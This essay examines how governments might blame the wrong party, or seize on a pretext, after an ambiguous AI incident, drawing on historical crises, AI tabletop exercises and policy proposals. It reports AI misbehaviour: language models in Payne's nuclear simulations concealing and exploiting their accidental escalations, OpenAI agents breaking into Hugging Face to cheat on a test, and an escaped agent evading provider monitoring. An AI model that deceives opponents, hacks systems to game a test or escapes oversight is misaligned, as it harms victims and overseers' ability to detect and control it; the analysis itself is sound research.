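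The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind, which the American think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. Some players represented American agencies such as the CIA, and others represented foreign governments, including China's, so unlike in RAND's exercise, players could respond on behalf of a suspected state. The report lists questions the teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but it does not record whom they blamed.

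The institute ran two exercises about losing control of AI that year. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that they revealed a "knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. The organisers had been looking for this gap, because members of their working group had already said that policymakers knew much less about the subject than AI laboratories did. They are probably right, but they published no measurements.

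The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a July exercise between leaders from AI companies and former senior officials. The company leaders expected the officials to use powerful AI tools and act decisively. The officials answered that industry had the expertise and that they did not trust the tools. In a real crisis, a government would need these two groups to agree quickly on who was responsible.

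European officials struggled to respond even when they knew who the attackers were. RAND's European branch ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival model with few safeguards appears that anyone can download. The players "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it", because no one had agreed beforehand when a run of attacks became a national crisis. They also depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about its risks.

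In other exercises the organisers decide in advance who is to blame. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran for members of the House, who had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The article appeared on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Rehearsing for a Chinese attack is sensible, but if Jervis is right that people tend to see what they expect, a politician who has practised only that case may be quicker to suspect China when no one knows who carried out the next attack.

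### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises, and studied how the models dealt with accidents. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

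When a side chose any step on the nuclear part of this scale, the lowest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident. The chance was higher if the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. In an accident, the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was unintended, and that side could tell its opponent in a public statement.

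Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. No model told its opponent that it had escalated by accident, although it was prompted to consider doing so. The models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had shown "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and ignoring their circumstances. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it unpredictable.

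Payne supports the finding about misreading with quotations but does not count how often it happened. Suspicion was also reasonable, because the models' opponents often deliberately went well beyond their announced intentions. Payne's tables imply roughly 100 large jumps of this kind, though it is unclear whether that number includes the accidents. Either way, a model that took every jump as deliberate would have been right more often than not. The models' mistake, if Payne reads the transcripts correctly, was to give no weight to the possibility of an accident. A hacking victim who has never considered that a runaway AI agent might be responsible makes the same mistake.

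The rules of the game help explain why the models did not admit accidents. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that admitted an accident might have lost an advantage. A government that fears nuclear war has stronger reasons to admit an accident than the models had.

*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, describes a 2018 crisis exercise called Red Horizon. When the American team's monitoring system crashed, its members wondered whether this was a cyberattack or a move by China. The crash had actually caused AI software to take over their forces and prepare to launch nuclear missiles at Russia and China. When they realised this, they asked how to signal that it was an error. They had less than a minute, and the specialist running their computer systems cancelled the launches by hand. The other teams learned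 of it only at the debriefing. This is one anecdote, and the essay also advertises the next exercise.

### The objection to the accident rule

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's accidents only made actions more severe and began only when a game had reached the nuclear stage. Three games included all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Payne reports this himself, but elsewhere he writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. The post also points out that these two games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain.

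The objection is strong against using the study to show how warlike AI models are, but weaker against the findings about blame. To learn how a player interprets a harmful accident, researchers have to include harmful accidents, and a missile that fails to launch would not provoke an accusation. Even so, a fairer design would have included accidents in both directions and made them rarer, since two per game is far more than leaders in a real crisis would expect.

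Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and AI companies have since released newer models. League and Dawson argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games to get beyond anecdotal evidence.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave OpenAI models and 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, the same simulated crisis near Taiwan, in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. All the expert teams knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, but their choices still changed with China's reaction, which the researchers varied at random. The models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. They also behaved much the same whether told to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". Those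 models are now old, but if newer ones have the same weakness, they will be poor stand-ins for a cabinet divided between hawks and doves.

### Players with no policy of their own

Exercises are much better at revealing misperception than pretext. A pretext serves a policy that someone already wanted, and players seldom have one. Nobody in RAND's exercise would have gained a bigger budget, a new law or a weaker Chinese competitor by blaming China, whereas a real cabinet would include people who had wanted sanctions on Chinese AI companies for years. In the threshold model, *D* was close to zero for every player, so their choices depended on *p*, which the organisers controlled through the evidence they supplied.

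The European exercises came a little closer. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so the players had a reason to play down the danger: acting against the company meant admitting a failure. The players also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements in preparedness. This was not a pretext, because the improvements would have been relevant to the attacks. But officials with less relevant plans could use a crisis in the same way.

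Researchers could test for pretext by privately telling half the teams in an exercise that their president already wants to ban Chinese AI models, giving every team the same ambiguous attack, and later revealing that China was innocent. If the briefed teams accused China sooner, or kept the ban after the correction, the secret aim would be the likely reason. Lamparth and colleagues' random assignment shows that such comparisons are practical. But the players would be following a written instruction, not pursuing their own ambitions, and officials might behave better when they know that researchers are observing them.

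Some rehearsals involve people with interests of their own. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were preparing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, described them as preparing for a political revolt against their products. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, notes that their preparations included "racing to educate members of Congress". He argues that advocates of cybersecurity policy have used such scenarios for thirty years, and that the press treats the scenarios as evidence of the threat.

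Companies that expect a disaster have good reason to prepare for it, and a rehearsal no more proves bad faith than a military's war plan does. But if a disaster happens, the companies' records of these rehearsals could show which laws they already planned to ask for, and whether those requests depended on who or what caused it.

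## What the cases share and what they imply for a serious AI incident

The table applies the five tests for telling sincere error from pretext to eleven incidents. Each row covers the people who decided how to respond, because others in the same government often knew more or less than they did.

| Incident and deciders | Prior policy | Evidence at the time | Treatment of doubts | Effect of correction | Policy without the incident | Outcome |
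|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 1898: McKinley | To end the war in Cuba | A court's finding of a mine, with no culprit | Overlooked the Navy's own doubters | Ignored Spain's offer of outside experts | War likely, but later | War |
| Dogger Bank, 1904: British cabinet | Divided over Russia | Certain who fired, not why | Left them to a commission | Came after the crisis | No ultimatum | Settlement |
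| Mukden, 1931: army plotters | To seize Manchuria | None, since they staged the explosion | Hid the truth from Tokyo | None | Seizure likely, but later | Occupation |
| Marco Polo Bridge, 1937: Japan's high command | Influence in North China, but no general war | Shots from an unknown hand | Officers disagreed | Truces failed | Uncertain | War |
| Panay, 1937: Roosevelt's administration | To stay out of the war in China | Strong signs of a deliberate attack | Kept them private | None | The same | Settlement |
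| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: the White House | Bombing targets and a draft resolution | A false translation, against Herrick's doubts | Kept them from Congress | None for years | Wider war likely, but no strike that week | Air strikes and war powers |
| Anthrax letters and Iraq, 2001–2003: Bush's administration | To remove Saddam Hussein | Weak on weapons, nothing sound on the letters | Left much dissent out of public claims | Invaded before inspectors had finished | Very probably the same | War |
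| Przewodów, 2022: Washington and Warsaw | To help Ukraine without fighting Russia | Radar tracks within a day | Admitted them | Ended talk of an attack | The same | No retaliation |
| Hacking with Claude, 2025: members of Congress | Chip controls and cybersecurity bills | Anthropic's account | Often ignored them | Not tested | Much the same | Renewed calls for older proposals |
| Chinese ship, 2026: American commanders | To keep nuclear parts from Iran | A false report in the usual format | Checked late | Cancelled the operation | No boarding planned | No boarding |
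| Hugging Face breach, 2026: members of Congress | Bills already drafted | OpenAI's confession | Two sponsors left out the prototype | Not tested | Much the same | Renewed calls for older proposals |

### Aims, evidence and timing

Leaders' existing aims predict the outcome better than the strength of the evidence does. Britain after Dogger Bank and the United States after the Panay knew for certain whose forces had killed their citizens, and both settled. In the five cases that ended in war, occupation or air strikes, no attacker had evidence that good against the country it attacked. In four of those five, the people who chose force had a documented aim that force would serve. The Marco Polo Bridge is a partial exception, since Japan's high command did not want the general war it got.

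A prior aim does not explain the timing, though. Johnson already had his list of bombing targets when a real attack took place on 2 August 1964, but he ordered a reprisal only two days later, after a false report of another attack. Governments can also come close to fighting without any such aim. Britain nearly went to war in 1904 because of an admiral's mistake, and American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake. Historians may also have contributed to the pattern, because they search the files for plans much harder after a war than after a settlement.

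Evidence that a radar operator or an analyst made an honest mistake does not show that a minister acted honestly, because in several cases one group made the mistake and another exploited it. In 1964 sailors and analysts misread the evidence, and officials who had already drafted a resolution used their mistake. Analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons, and Bush's advisers, who mostly believed them, used that judgement to argue publicly for war. The mistakes usually began with the people closest to the evidence, and the people who exploited them held higher office and had a policy to advance. Mukden was an exception, because officers in the field deceived ministers in the capital.

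Correcting the error changed a decision in only two of the eleven cases. NATO had radar data on the Przewodów missile within a day, and American officials found the chatbot's error before anyone boarded the ship. In both cases officials could still back down easily because they had not yet publicly accused or attacked anyone. In 1904 Britain agreed to wait for a commission, which helped as much as a correction would have. The Lytton Commission finished its report almost a year after Mukden, and the navy's engineers did not blame a coal fire for the loss of the Maine until 78 years after the war.

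These incidents can't show how often an ambiguous incident leads to war. The set is small, hand-picked and weighted towards wars, because wars leave inquiries and archives, while most incidents end with a protest and are left out of histories. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions two that did not lead to war. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they did not go to war when an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024. *America does not do accidental war if history is any guide*, Lo's column in the South China Morning Post, adds the USS Liberty, an American spy ship that Israel attacked in 1967. Including such cases would make escalation look much rarer. It would also strengthen the link between aims and outcomes,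 since the leaders in them mostly wanted to avoid a war.

Nobody died in any of the three AI cases, so they are a poor guide to how officials would behave after a disaster.

### Whether wars start by accident

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth for his book *The Causes of War*, and found it difficult to name one that was truly accidental. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply his finding to Taiwan. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first administration. He and Turpin argue that a military mishap can supply a pretext for war but not a cause, because leaders fight when they expect war to bring gains they cannot get peacefully. An American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane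 in 2001. Both incidents killed people, but neither created a serious prospect of war. They write that Beijing would be more likely to use such an event as a pretext today only if it already meant to fight.

Quackenbush (2023) makes a similar point in *The problem with accidental war*. Modern research suggests that the First World War, the usual example of an accidental war, came from deliberate choices, yet many theories of deterrence and bargaining still assume that a crisis can run out of control.

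Lo makes the same argument about the other side, claiming that an accident triggers a war only when Washington wants one. All three writers may be right that leaders need a motive, but if officials in both capitals believed this of each other, each side would take the other's angry response to a real accident as proof of a plan.

Theorists of inadvertent war accept that leaders make decisions. Van Evera's MIT teaching notes, *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, define an inadvertent war as one caused by actions that the actors did not expect or desire to cause war. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," but he worried about the decisions that frightened people make after a false alarm. If each side believes that striking first is a great advantage, and knows that the other side believes it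 too, an alarm can make an attack look like the cautious choice.

As an invented example, suppose a government loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. It does better to strike when it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 0.6. If its weapons could survive a surprise attack, so that it lost only 65 if struck first, it would do better to wait until the chance reached about 0.92. The government does not want war in either case. Schelling therefore recommended such forces, because a government that has them can wait and check whether an alarm is real.

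*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) describes a related danger. Once fighting has begun, ordinary military operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if neither side set out to use them. An article in E-International Relations suggests that the First World War and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war may have been inadvertent, but accepts that there have been few such wars.

The wars among the eleven cases mostly support Blainey. Somebody chose each of them, and only the fighting that followed the Marco Polo Bridge clash resembles what Schelling feared. There Chiang's precautions made even Ishiwara, who wanted to avoid a war, think he needed to take precautions too. Blainey could answer that both men still made choices, but if that is enough to rule out an accidental war, hardly any war could count as one, and his finding would be true almost by definition. His finding also leaves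 open whether Chiang and Ishiwara would have chosen differently with better information.

The Dogger Bank and Chinese ship cases fit the theory of inadvertent war better, because a mistake brought each government close to a clash it did not want. Blainey's finding also covers only wars. A government risks less by imposing sanctions, launching a retaliatory cyberattack or seizing a ship than by going to war, so officials can order these measures with less evidence and less thought. Governments are more likely to respond to an AI incident with measures like these than with war, so they could more easily order a response by mistake.

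### Why officials might blame the wrong party

Suppose that an attack on hospitals or the power supply kills people, and that for several days nobody knows whether a state, criminals or a runaway AI agent was responsible. One reason to expect an honest mistake is that leaders may want to respond before investigators have finished. Schelling's argument suggests that they have no military need to hurry, because a country that loses its electricity can still retaliate a month later. But public anger and fear of another attack could hurry them. Players in RAND's exercise expected that fear to push them towards aggressive measures.

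A skilled agent can also look like a state's hackers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how outsiders might recognise an AI system that had escaped control. They found that the two most useful signs in an agent's own behaviour were doing far more than its task required and applying the skill of a state to a trivial goal. Working around the clock was a weak clue because an impostor could easily imitate it.

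About three weeks after the study appeared, Hugging Face disclosed a breach that turned out to fit the second sign almost perfectly, because OpenAI's agents had broken in to cheat on a test. But investigators can notice the mismatch only if they know the intruder's goal, and Hugging Face apparently learned the goal from OpenAI. Otherwise, the intruder's skill would have suggested that a state was responsible.

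Private companies hold much of the best evidence, including records of what their models did. For now, an agent that relies on a leading model has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers. The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were more confident about monitoring this traffic than about any other method. Outsiders see less as an agent's work moves from the cloud to local machines. If the agent ran an open-weight model on computers it had broken into, there might be no record of it with any provider.

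*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, because aggressors are deterred only if they think they might be caught. The paper also warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. A government might therefore retaliate against the state it suspected, hoping to deter further attacks, when the attack had come from an AI that could not be deterred.

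Private evidence is easier to check when two companies hold it, as the victim and the developer did after the Hugging Face breach. AI can speed up an investigation, as it did for Hugging Face, or produce a false report, as it did about the Chinese ship.

The best objection to explaining wars by misperception is that error alone has seldom started one. Officials who want to avoid a fight usually find a reason to wait, and American and Chinese leaders have recently had such reasons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). This restraint would be much less dependable in a confrontation where each side expected the other to attack.

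### Why officials might use the incident anyway

Officials would have many policies ready. Bills on shutdowns, audits and reporting predate the Hugging Face breach, and the administration had considered blacklisting Chinese laboratories. In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the government also promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending networks and disrupting opponents. After a disaster, officials could cite the need for better defences as a reason to deploy agents faster, while their critics could cite the same disaster as a reason to stop.

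This already happened on a small scale in July. Lieu used the breach to argue for a power to shut down AI systems. The day after OpenAI confessed, Willison called the breach the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was harming security (*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026).

Another reason to expect a pretext is that the public could not check the evidence. In *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, a study for the US Army War College, Gurantz (2024) argues that challenging an exaggerated threat takes independent information, credibility and a way to reach the public. Outsiders can check some claims about an army against commercial satellite photographs, but they rarely have a comparable way to check claims about a company's server logs.

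Gurantz also explains why one incident can change so many minds. People may reasonably trust their government in an emergency because they expect to punish it later if it misled them, and a dramatic event can convince each of them that everyone else now supports action. That later punishment is unlikely if the logs stay secret.

The best reply is that a policy written in advance may still be a good answer to the incident. The groups that would use an incident also want different things, so some have reason to expose a false claim. Companies that sell or depend on open models would closely examine any accusation against a Chinese model. Officials also need to want the policy badly enough, and Trump allowed chip sales to China despite Anthropic's accusation.

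Gurantz criticises Lebow for treating the justification of hostility as a separate type of crisis, because governments try to justify themselves in every crisis and may invent excuses even when they hope to avoid war. On this view, officials sincerely alarmed by an AI attack might still exaggerate what they know, and their response could combine error and pretext.

### When the developer confesses

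If a developer admits early that its own agent was responsible, as OpenAI did, governments may have little room for either error or pretext. Relying on such an admission in the next incident would be risky. OpenAI traced the breach partly by luck, and no one was hurt. A company whose agent had killed people would face lawsuits and possibly prosecution, and its lawyers might advise silence. Washington might not believe a Chinese company that confessed. When an unknown person runs an open-weight model, the developer may not know that its model was involved.

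The law often does not require companies to admit incidents early. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the rules in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, although developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls even without proof of harm. A company could therefore keep quiet about some escapes until they caused harm. It would then have to admit both the escape and its earlier silence, which would make an honest confession harder to make and to believe.

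### What would tip the balance

Greater harm makes both error and pretext more likely. Officials need less certainty before they act, because the government has more to gain by punishing a culprit and because waiting might look like negligence after hundreds of deaths. The public also becomes more willing to accept measures that lawmakers had previously refused.

Errors are more likely during a crisis. During the war with Iran, officers were quick to believe a false report about weapons parts. In a confrontation over Taiwan, many Americans would probably assume that China was behind an unexplained failure at an American port. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* counts the fog of war among the "accelerants" that could turn an accidental collision or another country's provocation into a war between the United States and China.

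The model's country of origin matters more for pretext. If an American company's agent were responsible, the argument would probably be mostly about domestic regulation. If the agent ran on a Chinese model, people who already wanted sanctions or a ban could use the incident to argue for them, even if an American criminal had operated the agent. A state could also attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent, as Japan blamed poor visibility for its sinking of the Panay. A victim that wanted to avoid a fight might accept the excuse.

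Honest error is therefore most likely if many people die during a confrontation between the United States and China and no developer comes forward. Pretext becomes more likely if the harm is serious, the evidence is secret and the model comes from a country that officials already wanted to punish. Officials could also move from error to pretext, as the White House did after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, if they sincerely blamed a rival in the first days and stood by the charge after the evidence changed.

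### Matching remedies to causes

Sharing evidence and talking directly help correct honest mistakes, because people who have made one want to know about it. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of AI companies, and agreements under which cloud providers would share data with monitors. They accept that public sources alone are not enough to detect an escaped system in real time or with high confidence. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes shared definitions, regular exchanges of information, procedures for notifying the other government and a joint review after each incident. Lawfare points to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which leaders used to try to calm tensions during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Schelling thought that simply telling an adversary about an accident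 and asking it to sit still could reduce its alarm.

Pottinger and Turpin doubt that hotlines with China would do much. Beijing has suspended military contacts several times this century and has typically restored them in return for concessions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* supports a new channel but notes that China left a defence telephone link unused in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, after a dispute over a balloon. Both were political quarrels, and China used silence to show displeasure. Chinese officials would have more reason to answer if they feared being blamed for something they had not done.

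The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to could prepare such a channel. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend limiting the talks to shared technical dangers such as cyberattacks and leaving out export controls. This would also make it harder for either side to use an accident report to bargain over trade. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, cites OpenAI's runaway agent as a reason to keep talking, though it complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda.

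Governments also need to learn from mistakes that they catch in time. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. But their proposed system would have discarded a case involving military targeting, because existing AI rules exclude military uses. It might also have discarded the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, even though that incident came closer to an armed clash than any other AI incident described here.

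None of this would stop a government that was looking for an excuse. The best recent attempt to stop one was the American response to Russia's military build-up around Ukraine. On 3 December 2021 the United States announced that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops and published satellite photographs. In January it accused Russia of sending saboteurs to stage an incident in eastern Ukraine, and on 2 February it revealed a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack. It also kept its troops out of Ukraine and continued to negotiate, to give Russia fewer excuses. Russian-backed separatists still released a video of a supposed Ukrainian saboteur, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

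The American disclosures exposed Russia's pretext but did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. Gurantz argues that they helped Washington win support for Ukraine, and notes that even prominent critics of American policy accept that Putin started the war. He admits that the invasion might have produced the same reaction without them, and many countries kept normal relations with Russia. The method also depended on excellent intelligence, and the government could publish only part of it without revealing its sources. Some allies had doubted the early warnings because of Washington's claims about Iraqi weapons twenty years earlier.

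A similar approach to AI would mean publishing evidence that a rival planned to stage or exploit an incident. Journalists, opposition politicians and researchers would have to expose a pretext at home, and they can compare new proposals with drafts written before the incident. Legislators could also make emergency measures expire unless an independent inquiry confirmed who was responsible. This would not affect officials who had made an honest mistake and were willing to correct it, but it would make the incident less useful to anyone who wanted the measure regardless of what had happened.

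A remedy for honest misperception can make the problem of pretext worse, and vice versa. A government that has already decided to act can use a hotline to appear reasonable while it prepares, a tactic the scholar Evan Braden Montgomery calls "counterfeit diplomacy". A public warning that China might fake an AI accident would make a real one harder to believe, and Chinese officials who expected disbelief would have less reason to report it.
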